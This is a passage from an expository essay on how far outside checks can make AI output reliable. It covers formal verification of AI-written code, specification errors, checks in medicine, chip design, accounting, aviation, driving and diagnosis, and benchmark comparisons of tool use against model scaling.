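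The work took a few weeks, but this is not directly comparable with seL4's 20 person-years. The seL4 proof covers all the behavior required by the kernel's specification, while most of the new proofs cover only the absence of crashes and similar failures. A program that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy that property. For a payroll library, such a proof would rule out a crash on an unusual file, but the library could still calculate a salary incorrectly.

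The proofs also do not cover multithreaded programs or parts of a library that the fuzz tests never reach. OpenNET adds that the formal model excludes faulty hardware and dynamic linking, in which a program loads some of its code from other files when it starts. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies only to the repaired version, not to old copies still in use. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs it could not prove safe.

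A proof about source code usually assumes that the compiler translates it correctly, but compilers have bugs. Working on the compiled machine code avoids that assumption, which is a major advantage, and the same method works for any programming language that compiles to it. However, most servers and laptops do not use RISC-V processors, and a library compiled for another processor is a different set of instructions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the more complicated instruction set used in most PCs and servers.

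Two smaller parts of the Anthropic project addressed more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard for its format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python's behavior. The researchers then ran 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the several hundred differences were known edge cases. Testing was still necessary because no proof could have shown how well the formal description matched Python itself.

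Another zlib project, lean-zip, shows that errors can remain in code that a proof doesn't cover. Ten AI agents built and proved it in Lean without human help. A post on kirancodes.me reports fuzz tests that found no faults in the proved compression code. The tests did find a memory error in the supporting code that Lean supplies to every program, and a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which the agents had not verified.

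Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the program and the properties proved about it. Even proofs about compiled code depend on descriptions of the processor and of Linux that could contain mistakes. Researchers found bugs in seL4 and in CompCert, a verified C compiler, despite years of expert review. Far fewer experts will read each proof that models now produce.

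### Specifications as the main source of error

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects the difficulty to move to the specification, which states what the program should do, because a checker rejects any invalid proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the same argument from experience at Runtime Verification. The company sells verification services, so it benefits if specifications need expert attention.

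An incomplete specification is easy to write. Suppose a hospital wants a list of its nurses in order of salary, and the specification requires only that no salary in the output be lower than the one before it. A program that returns an empty list satisfies this, and a proof checker will confirm it. The specification also has to require that the output contain every nurse in the input exactly once.

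Several benchmarks test whether models can produce the code, the specification and the proof together. VERINA (Ye et al., 2025) contains 189 tasks in Lean. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61.4% of them and a sound and complete specification for 51.0%, but proved only 3.6% in a single attempt. CLEVER, another 2025 benchmark, has 161 problems. For each, the model must write a specification equivalent to a hidden one, then a program that provably satisfies it. At first, no model fully solved more than one problem.

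Models have improved quickly since then. According to ScienceToStartup's summary of a 2026 paper, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the CLEVER problems. On the part of the benchmark that the researchers considered correct, CLEVER's own scoring also accepted 81.3%. Some of the gap may come from ambiguous problem descriptions, for which two different specifications can both be reasonable.

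These problems are short, self-contained and clearly described, while real systems are harder to describe. Tolmach and Klaus report results from SysMoBench, which asks models to describe existing software in TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave. The descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code. In one case, Claude had to describe how Etcd, a database that runs on several computers, keeps its copies consistent. It wrote essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code, so a proof about that description would not have applied to Etcd itself.

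Asking another model to review specifications helps only partly. In a study of Verus, a proof tool for Rust, model-written specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones. According to Tolmach and Klaus, AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. A reviewer of that quality would cut specification errors to about a quarter, a gain of 0.6 of a nine in reliability. Nearly all the remaining errors would still come from the specification.

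A more reliable approach is to take the specification from something that already exists. The 123-library project used fuzz tests, and its zlib proof used a published standard. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a system that translates Rocq code into Lean and automatically generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. Models completed 97% of the 1,276 statements in a programming textbook this way. A hospital replacing an old payroll program could require the new one to give the same results. The new program would then repeat any mistakes in the old results but add no new ones.

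Writing a specification can be useful even if it is incomplete. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) reports that AI agents, with almost no human involvement, wrote more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three existing codebases and found real bugs in a drone's flight software. The number of theorems does not measure how much of the software's behavior they cover, but developers can confirm and fix each bug.

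The hardest errors to specify are violations of rules that nobody wrote down. For example, a payroll program might have a logic bug that lets a manager approve her own pay rise. The program would not crash, every value would have the right type, and the tests would pass unless someone had thought of that case. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The paper compares four ways of using language models to look for them, and the simplest methods worked best.

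## Which high-stakes tasks can be checked from outside

Code is unusually easy to check, because a machine can run it, test it or prove things about it before anyone relies on it. Most other high-stakes work is harder to check. A check from outside is useful there if five conditions hold:

1. Someone can state precisely what counts as correct.
2. A machine can read the facts that decide the matter.
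3. The verdict arrives before a mistake does harm.
4. Checking costs less than doing the work again.
5. The part that a machine can check contains most of the serious errors.

A question about a nurse's pay meets all five. Majumdar's three types of task are based only on whether the input or further context settles the answer, not on time, cost or harm.

The harm errors cause can matter more than their number. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in a hospital's drug orders. Ninety are rounding errors that cost $10 each to fix, and ten send a drug to the wrong patient and cost $10,000 each. A check that catches every rounding error removes 90% of the mistakes but less than 1% of the cost ($900 of $100,900).

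### Drug doses and clinical scores

Doctors use published formulas to turn a patient's measurements into a dose or a risk score. The formula defines the right answer, and a computer can apply it with very little computation and return the result before treatment. The difficulty is finding the inputs, which are often hard to locate in a doctor's notes.

*MedCalc-Bench* (2024) tests models on 55 such calculators. The model reads a patient's notes and must calculate, for example, how well the kidneys clear waste. The paper sorts mistakes into wrong formulas, wrong inputs, wrong arithmetic and everything else.

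Many mistakes in medical calculations come from misremembering the formula rather than from the patient's details. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) added the right formula to each question, which raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. The model could run Python code in both cases, so the gain came mainly from no longer having to remember the formula.

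Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, separated reading from calculating. GPT-5.5 wrote one Python program for each calculator. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then read each patient's notes and filled in the inputs, and the program did the rest. These are the results on 1,100 cases:

| What applied the formula | Wrong answers | Error rate |
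|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B itself | 336 | 30.5% |
| A program that GPT-5.5 wrote from memory | 294 | 26.7% |
| A program that GPT-5.5 wrote from published rules and repaired after tests | 146 | 13.3% |

When the program used a formula recalled from memory, exact arithmetic removed only an eighth of the errors. Looking up the rules and repairing the program halved the remaining errors, though the experiment does not separate the effects of those two steps. Overall, the system cut errors by about 56%, a gain of about 0.36 of a nine in reliability.

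Of the 146 remaining errors, 80 came from wrong inputs and 66 from faulty programs. One wrong input involved a man with chest pain who was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. To match the benchmark's answer, the model had to infer from the drug that he had high cholesterol. It did not, and his heart-risk score came out as 4 instead of 5. The benchmark's answer is debatable, because the man had diabetes and doctors also prescribe atorvastatin to people with diabetes whose cholesterol is normal, so a calculator cannot settle which score is right.

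One of the faulty programs converted a dose of hydrocortisone into the equivalent dose of dexamethasone, another steroid. It searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found the shorter word inside the longer one, and applied cortisone's conversion factor. It returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg, about a fifth too little. Eight randomly chosen test cases had not exposed the bug. The hospital would use the same program for everyone, so every patient on hydrocortisone would get the same error.

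Human programmers make such mistakes too. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's reference calculators. In one program, "liver disease" was misspelled, so no patient received points for it. Another used a conversion factor of 0.13 for patches of fentanyl, a strong opioid, where US guidance gives 2.4. The benchmark's 6.03 mg also seems to come from rounding a factor too early, since the usual equivalence (20 mg of hydrocortisone to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone) gives 6.11 mg.

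A hospital can correct a calculator once and benefit from the correction every time the calculator is used, so careful review is worth the effort. The hospital can also take patients' weights and laboratory results straight from its database. Inputs that require a doctor's judgment, such as whether a patient's history is suspicious, will still need review.

### Chip design

If a model rewrites part of a chip to save power, engineers can use an equivalence checker to prove that the new circuit gives the same outputs as the old one for every input.

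For example, the circuit "a AND (b OR c)" is equivalent to "(a AND b) OR (a AND c)". If the model instead writes "(a AND b) OR c", the outputs differ when a is 0 and c is 1. The checker feeds both circuits the same inputs and connects their outputs to a gate that outputs 1 only when the two differ. A solver then searches for an input that makes the gate output 1. If it proves that none exists, the circuits are equivalent. If it finds one, the engineers have an example of the fault.

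Testing cannot prove that two large circuits always give the same output, because there are too many inputs to try. An adder for two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3 × 10^38. The solver instead reasons about the structure of the circuits. For circuits with memory, the checker usually pairs each stored bit in one design with its counterpart in the other and compares the logic between the stored bits. Some circuits, especially multipliers, can still be too hard for the solver, and engineers then have to break the problem into smaller parts.

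Chip design meets the five conditions better than almost any other field of physical engineering, partly because a fault costs so much after manufacture. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong because entries were missing from a table on the chip. The recall cost Intel $475 million.

Equivalence checking would have missed that fault if the original description had the same missing entries as the finished circuit, because the two would have matched. Catching it would then require comparing the circuit with the mathematical definition of division, as chipmakers have since done. Engineers also simulate the whole chip, because proofs about its parts may not cover how they work together, and they test finished chips for manufacturing defects.

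### Accounting and tax

Accountants check their books by reconciliation, comparing two independent records of the same transactions. If a model enters a $5,400 payment as $4,500, the company's books will differ from the bank statement by $900. The difference is also a clue to the cause, because swapping two neighboring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine.

Reconciliation does not show what a payment was for. If the model records a new roof as a repair instead of an investment, every total still matches, but the company may deduct too much from this year's taxable profit. A rule engine, a program that applies tax law as formal rules, has the same limitation because it correctly calculates the tax for whatever category the model recorded, even if that category is wrong.

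Tax statistics suggest how much an independent record helps. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that taxpayers fail to report about 1% of income such as wages, which employers report to the government and withhold tax from. For income that nobody else reports, such as many cash payments, the figure is about 55%. These figures reflect human error and evasion, not AI mistakes, and withholding accounts for part of the difference. But a model that prepares tax returns has the same problem, because a rule engine can't detect income that isn't in any record.

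### Aircraft and robots

A flight controller has no time to retry a rejected answer or ask a person, so engineers can give it a backup instead. In the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced for control systems, a complex controller flies the aircraft until a monitor detects that the aircraft is approaching an unsafe state. A simple controller that engineers have verified then takes over.

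Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe a version for machines that use learned models:

1. The learned model proposes an action, and the system carries it out if it satisfies the safety rules.
2. If it breaks a rule, the monitor sends that rule back and requests another action.
3. If the new action also breaks a rule, the verified backup acts instead.

The proof that this is safe is short, because every action either passes the check or comes from the backup. It assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action, that the backup always has a safe action that leads to a state where it will have another, and that the sensors and software stay within their stated limits. It assumes nothing about the learned model, so it holds for a model of any size.

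The safety rules have to account for what could happen next. A steep dive may be safe when it begins but leave the backup too little height to pull out. Black-box Simplex, a variant that Nora Ammann (2025) describes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore checks whether the backup could still recover the aircraft. It only has to check about two time steps ahead, because the backup can take over at the next step.

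One of the best records of such a system comes from the F-16, a fighter flown by human pilots. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot has lost consciousness. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. According to the laboratory, 75% of F-16 deaths occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Those figures imply that it could prevent 73.5% of F-16 deaths, a gain of about 0.6 of a nine, and that a perfect version could prevent only 75%.

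Monitors are attractive in aviation because testing cannot show that a controller is safe enough. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly that long. With a monitor, engineers can concentrate their proofs on a small program and a simple controller. The design has since spread to spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering.

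A machine can pass its safety checks and still fail at its job, as a delivery robot would if it stopped whenever it was unsure. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most monitors check for collisions, road boundaries and a workable fallback, but not whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints with the fuel or time it has left.

### Driving

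Software can check a driving plan against the speed limit, the distance to the car ahead and a red light, but only if the car has perceived them correctly. No database records what is on a given stretch of road at this moment. If the camera system mistakes a child for a shadow, a plan to drive on may pass every check.

A second sensor gives a partial check. Bansal and colleagues describe a safety layer that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and a conventional algorithm instead of a neural network. At distance x, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle whose height y satisfies

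y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose this guarantees that the car will detect a half-meter obstacle within 30 meters. A car that brakes at 6 meters per second squared can stop in that distance from about 68 km/h, ignoring its reaction time. The guarantee therefore holds only up to a certain speed and for obstacles above a certain height.

It also covers only whether an obstacle exists. The safety layer cannot distinguish a child from a trash can or predict whether either will move into the road. In the earlier version, it could only respond with a full stop, which can be too cautious. The new version lets the safety layer use the neural network's lane markings to better identify which obstacles are in the way. Safety standards normally forbid this because an error in the network could weaken the check, but Bansal and colleagues derive conditions under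 which the original guarantee still holds.

### Cancer screening

In breast screening, further tests and a biopsy can show within weeks whether radiologists were right to suspect cancer. A clear result may take years to check, because a missed cancer becomes known only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of 105,934 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read it and marked suspicious areas. The trial took so long because the researchers then had to wait up to two years for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings.

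Without that wait, they could not have calculated sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the detection rates from an earlier report on the trial:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
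| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, screening missed 19.5% of cancers instead of 26.2%, a gain of 0.13 of a nine, with no increase in false alarms. AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The drop in interval cancers alone could be due to chance, but the results did show that AI did not raise their rate by more than the trial's preset margin of 20%.

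The trial measured how reliable the system is on average, but an average cannot be used to check whether a particular woman's clear result is correct. A second radiologist could reread her mammogram, but that means doing the work again and may lead to the same mistake.

Error rates can also go out of date during the wait. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. When the researchers ran the system at 12 working clinics without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough that they had to adjust its threshold for flagging a mammogram.

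### Diagnosis

More information could in principle settle a diagnosis, but getting it may require an expensive scan, a risky biopsy or weeks of waiting. Software can check a proposed treatment for allergies and drug interactions and calculate risk scores, but it cannot look up which disease a patient has.

Sánchez cites estimates that about 5% of US outpatients receive a wrong or missed diagnosis each year, and that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people. Fifteen conditions account for more than half of this harm, so a check for those alone could have high coverage, if one existed. Such a check would be hard to build. In an independent test, a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

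Hospitals mostly rely on doctors to catch the model's mistakes. In a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 76% on written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors evidently did not recognize when the model was right and they were wrong. In other experiments, doctors' accuracy fell sharply when an AI system gave them a wrong suggestion. GPT-4 is an old model and the trial used written cases, but a better model does not by itself make doctors better at judging its answers.

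Relying on AI may weaken the human check. In one study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterward. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so something else may have caused the decline.

### Legal argument and policy advice

Programs can check whether a legal brief's citations exist, whether its quotations are accurate and whether it was filed on time, but they cannot establish that its argument is right. A judge decides that months later, and an appeals court may disagree. Even a ruling in the client's favor does not prove that every argument was sound, because the judge may have relied on only one of them.

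Policy advice is even harder to check. Suppose a government asks a model whether to raise the minimum wage. Software can check the arithmetic, compare each statistic with its source and find contradictions between assumptions. But the effect on employment takes years to appear, and no one can observe what would have happened under the other choice. People may also disagree about the right policy even if they agree about its effects, because they weigh the interests of workers, employers and customers differently.

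*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) is the plan for a British research program on mathematical guarantees for AI. It similarly concedes that a checker may have to verify that models of the economy, the climate and epidemics are consistent instead of correct where causes are uncertain. That would still catch mistakes such as two forecasts that assume different population growth, but advice can be consistent and still be entirely wrong.

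The table summarizes what outside checks can and cannot establish in each of these tasks.

| Task | Checkable part | Uncheckable part | Source of the remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses and clinical scores | Formula, units, arithmetic | Judgments recorded in notes | Wrong inputs, faulty calculators |
| Chip design | Whether two circuits behave alike | Whether the design meets users' needs | Faulty or incomplete specification |
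| Accounting and tax | Totals, matches with outside records | Purpose of a payment, unrecorded income | Wrong categories, missing records |
| Aircraft and robots | Limits on movement, ability to recover | Conditions the safety model leaves out | Sensor faults, unforeseen situations |
| Driving | Traffic rules, presence of large obstacles | What objects are and what they will do | Wrong perception and prediction |
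| Cancer screening | Suspicious results, by further tests | Clear results, until years later | Missed cancers |
| Diagnosis | Scores, allergies, drug interactions | Which disease explains the symptoms | Missing information, poor judgment |
| Legal argument | Citations, quotations, deadlines | Whether the argument is right | Misread law, weak reasoning |
| Policy advice | Arithmetic, sources, consistency | Effects and priorities | Wrong forecasts, disputed values |

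### How far guarantees reach into the physical world

Some researchers believe that formal guarantees could cover much more of the physical world than they do today. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems should give a quantitative guarantee of safety, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. This would need a world model that describes what the AI's actions could cause, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification according to the model.

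World models vary in how trustworthy they are. The weakest kind is a neural network that makes predictions but that no one can inspect. Models of cause and effect that human experts have audited are more trustworthy, and models proven to follow from the laws of physics are more trustworthy still. One system can combine several kinds, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

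In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. His example is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Eliminating all the software risk would still leave about 80% of the total, a gain of only about 0.1 of a nine of reliability.

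Dickson considers biology far harder. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested in an earlier paper that DNA synthesis machines could come with a proof that they cannot make dangerous sequences. But he argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers managed to simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the body's starting state and confirm that the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

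Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. One of their answers is to include the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.1%, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The formula makes uncertainty explicit, but someone still has to estimate ε, and that estimate too may leave out an unforeseen event.

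They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because an attacker only needs to predict the world well enough for one plan to work, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. The attacker's knowledge may also be spread through a neural network that no one can audit. Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them visible.

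Ammann replied to Dickson in 2025 that a model can be useful without being exact. For example, it can be used to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Similarly, to show that a virus cannot infect people, she proposes checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a body. The check would reject more than necessary, including some helpful gene therapies, so that it never accepts a virus that can infect people.

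This avoids the simulation that Dickson considers impossible, but it needs a trustworthy model of how proteins interact. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds considers that kind of biology far beyond current science. The check also covers only one route to harm, and Dickson mentioned another, in which someone inserts a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

Steve Omohundro suggested a much easier check in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would make only those. The machine would then only have to compare two strings of letters, which a program can do perfectly. The board would make the biological judgments, but the program would enforce its mistakes too, and researchers would have to wait for approval of each new sequence. Someone would also have to prevent tampering with the machine.

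Both sides accept that a proof applies only to a model of a system. They disagree about how many physical systems have a model that is conservative enough to be safe and precise enough to be useful. Ammann names electricity grids and supply chains as good candidates, but concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on how individual people behave. That excludes much of diagnosis, legal argument and policy advice.

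The British program, which the government's research agency ARIA funds, has since turned to software first. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI was advancing faster than he had expected and that results come sooner in information technology than in physical engineering. His leading idea was to demonstrate a formally verified firewall protecting the internet connections of power grids and water systems. The 2026 plan by Ammann, who now directs the program, starts with cybersecurity and leaves energy, transport and medical devices until the tools mature.

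The plan's main precedent is an American military project that put formally verified software on vehicles, including a helicopter that carries a crew. The verified parts withstood sustained attacks by security experts. Like the proofs for the Mars rover, that result concerned the software and did not guarantee that the helicopter would fly safely.

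## Outside checks compared with scaling the model

A hospital that wants fewer wrong AI answers about pay can build checks for its own questions or wait for a better model. People who work on AI disagree about which will improve reliability more.

### The case for each route

In April 2026 Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, argued that the use of AI agents will be "more limited by defect rate than capabilities". People will accept frequent mistakes if they are trivial, as in a summary of an email about a soccer league. If the mistakes are rare but serious, only experts can use the agent, because someone has to find and repair the damage. For everyone to be able to use an agent, its mistakes must be both rare and minor. Brooker looks outside the model for much of the improvement. An agent repeatedly acts and receives feedback, so good feedback can make it far better than the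 model alone, and bad feedback can make it worse. His employer sells tools for this purpose, such as software that enforces fixed rules on an agent's tool calls.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed whether compute alone could make agents reliable. Cotra imagined an agent that triple-checks every step of planning a wedding and is therefore too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan had seen nothing to suggest that developers could solve reliability "simply by using more compute", without further innovation. He was talking mainly about the compute an agent uses while it works, and he said that a successful demonstration would convince him. He expected agents to eventually learn to handle unusual cases without people writing code for each one, but largely by working in real organizations, which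 takes time.

The best-known argument for scaling is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton observed that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually overtook those programs. On this view, if a hospital writes elaborate instructions for handling pay questions, a newer model will soon make them unnecessary.

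Scaling can also improve the parts of a task that no tool covers. For example, a better model is more likely to notice that a nurse wants her annual salary rather than her monthly pay.

Sutton's argument counts against some kinds of outside help more than others. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with computation. A proof checker fits his argument well because it lets a model search through thousands of attempts and recognize a valid one, without advising it on how to prove the theorem. The argument counts more heavily against a prompt that tells the model which steps to follow. It doesn't apply to retrieving new information, such as a pay table that the hospital published yesterday, because more computation can't supply it.

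### The same models with and without tools

If scaling makes tools unnecessary, their benefit should shrink as models improve. Bellam (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* and fixed the hypotheses and statistical tests before the main runs. Nine open models had to find the functions that a software repair would change. All could search the code for exact words, and in some runs they could also search by meaning and use a map of how the parts of the program connect.

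For the Qwen3 family, the extra tools raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points at 0.6 billion parameters, 10.1 points at 4 billion and only 2.6 points at 32 billion. The gain at 32 billion narrowly missed the study's standard for a reliable result. Bellam also gave the models fake tools that looked the same but returned random parts of the program. The fake tools did not help, and they made two small models worse, so the gain came from the information the real tools returned.

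Over 1,250 tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model with all the tools was still 4.6 points less accurate than the 32-billion-parameter model with only the word search. The large model needed the tools less, since it found the right code without them in 63% of runs, compared with 27% to 37% for small models. It was also much more likely to answer correctly when Bellam gave the models the right code directly.

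Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE-Bench*, compared models on short factual questions and on olympiad-level mathematics, where the main tools were search and code respectively:

| Model | Facts, no tools | Facts, with tools | Mathematics, no tools | Mathematics, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.8% | 39.0% | 30.8% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.8% | 45.0% | 34.8% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.4% | 73.2% | 17.4% | 17.4% |
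| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 60.6% | 63.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 40.4% | 68.4% | 60.0% |

On factual questions, moving from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B, a model eight times larger, added 2 points, while giving the smaller model tools added 35. In mathematics, tools barely narrowed the gap between the Qwen models and GPT-5, because the difficulty there is turning the problem into the right calculation. GPT-5.4 lost accuracy with tools, but this may be specific to this test, since OpenAI measured fewer factual errors when its models could browse.

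The largest gains came on problems that require a long search. Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, gave twelve models 329 puzzles, such as coloring a network so that no two linked points match. The models worked either unaided or with Python and general-purpose solvers. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | Solved without tools | Solved with tools | Share of failures removed |
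|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9% | 62.3% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% | 64% |

Flash-Lite, a cheap model, solved more puzzles with tools than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without them. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B improved very little or did worse with tools, although they had scored well above Flash-Lite without them. The tools helped only models that could translate a puzzle into a program the solver could run, and most of those models needed several tries. When Pati and colleagues counted only the puzzles that Sonnet had solved within four rounds of tool use instead of eight, its score fell from 70.5% to 33.7%.

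Part of the gain came from reaching the limit on answer length less often. Without tools, GPT-5.5 failed 109 puzzles, 55 of them because it reached the limit. With tools it failed 63, only 10 of them for that reason. Its other failures hardly changed, from 54 to 53. A longer limit might therefore have given GPT-5.5 some of the same benefit without tools. Sonnet, which ran without extended reasoning, improved instead by giving far fewer wrong answers. Few of its failures had come from the length limit.

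On harder questions that mix knowledge and reasoning, the stronger of two models gained less from tools. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page about the 2,500-question test with the same name, reports that search and code raised Claude Mythos Preview's score from 56.8% to 64.7%. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists a rise from 42.7% to 60.0% for a later version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The gap between the models narrowed from 14 points to 5, although they may not have had the same tools.

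Yet the gap remains wide on some tasks even for the strongest models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes a test with 100 requests about real PDF documents. Fable 5 met the strict standard on 29.8% of them, compared with 24.9% for the previous best model. It met the standard on 72.7% with Anthropic's internal software around it, and on 87.6% with Python tools. The Python tools removed over four fifths of the failures, a gain of about 0.75 of a nine, compared with about 0.03 from the change of model.

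No single trend fits all these results. A very small model often can't use a tool, and a very large one may already do what the tool does, so the benefit can be greatest for mid-sized models, as it was for Qwen3. On harder tasks, such as longer calculations or messier documents, even the largest model may need a tool.

### Whether agents have become more dependable

The hospital can't determine from average accuracy whether an agent that answered a question correctly today will do so tomorrow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Stephan Rabanser, Narayanan and colleagues measured this consistency separately for 15 models released over 24 months. They had the models attempt each task five times, using customer-service tasks from τ-bench and general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark.

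The researchers calculate consistency as the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that solves every task half the time scores 0. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 1, although its accuracy is also 50%. The second agent is more useful to a hospital, which can learn which questions it gets wrong and send those to a person.

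The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness is how well the agent copes with rephrased requests, failing tools and changed data formats, and predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, even though accuracy rose considerably. Models became better at estimating their own chance of success, but small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to attempt a task. Many agents coped better with failing tools than with rephrased requests.

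These results do not show that failure rates are falling slowly, because consistency can drop as an agent improves. An agent that fails every task every time has a consistency of 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If all tasks are equally hard and an agent's success rate rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, returning to 0.64 only at a 90% success rate. Some of the lag may therefore come from models passing through the middle of this range. The researchers accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but say that current agents are far from perfect. Newer models have made progress, as GPT-6 Astra's results on repeated business tasks showed.

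The study's results also do not support tools over scaling. A tool removes variation only from the step it performs, and the agents were still inconsistent even though they all had tools, which on GAIA included a web browser and a code interpreter.

Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap* (2026) uses this study and ten recent benchmarks to argue that reliability grows more slowly than capability. Its comparison over time is weak. It objects that average accuracy measures capability rather than reliability, but then uses average accuracy on two realistic benchmarks to show that reliability lags, and those benchmarks may simply be harder.

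Its figures for TaxBench, a set of real tax tasks, are more informative. GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded on about 78% of single attempts and on all five attempts about 29% of the time. If every task had the same 22% risk of failure on each attempt, the model would succeed five times in a row 29% of the time (0.78⁵). The failures therefore look scattered rather than confined to certain tasks. If so, the model can usually produce a right answer, and a check that detects wrong ones would let it try again. Accountants have such a check for totals but not for the purpose of a payment.

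### A blackjack simulation

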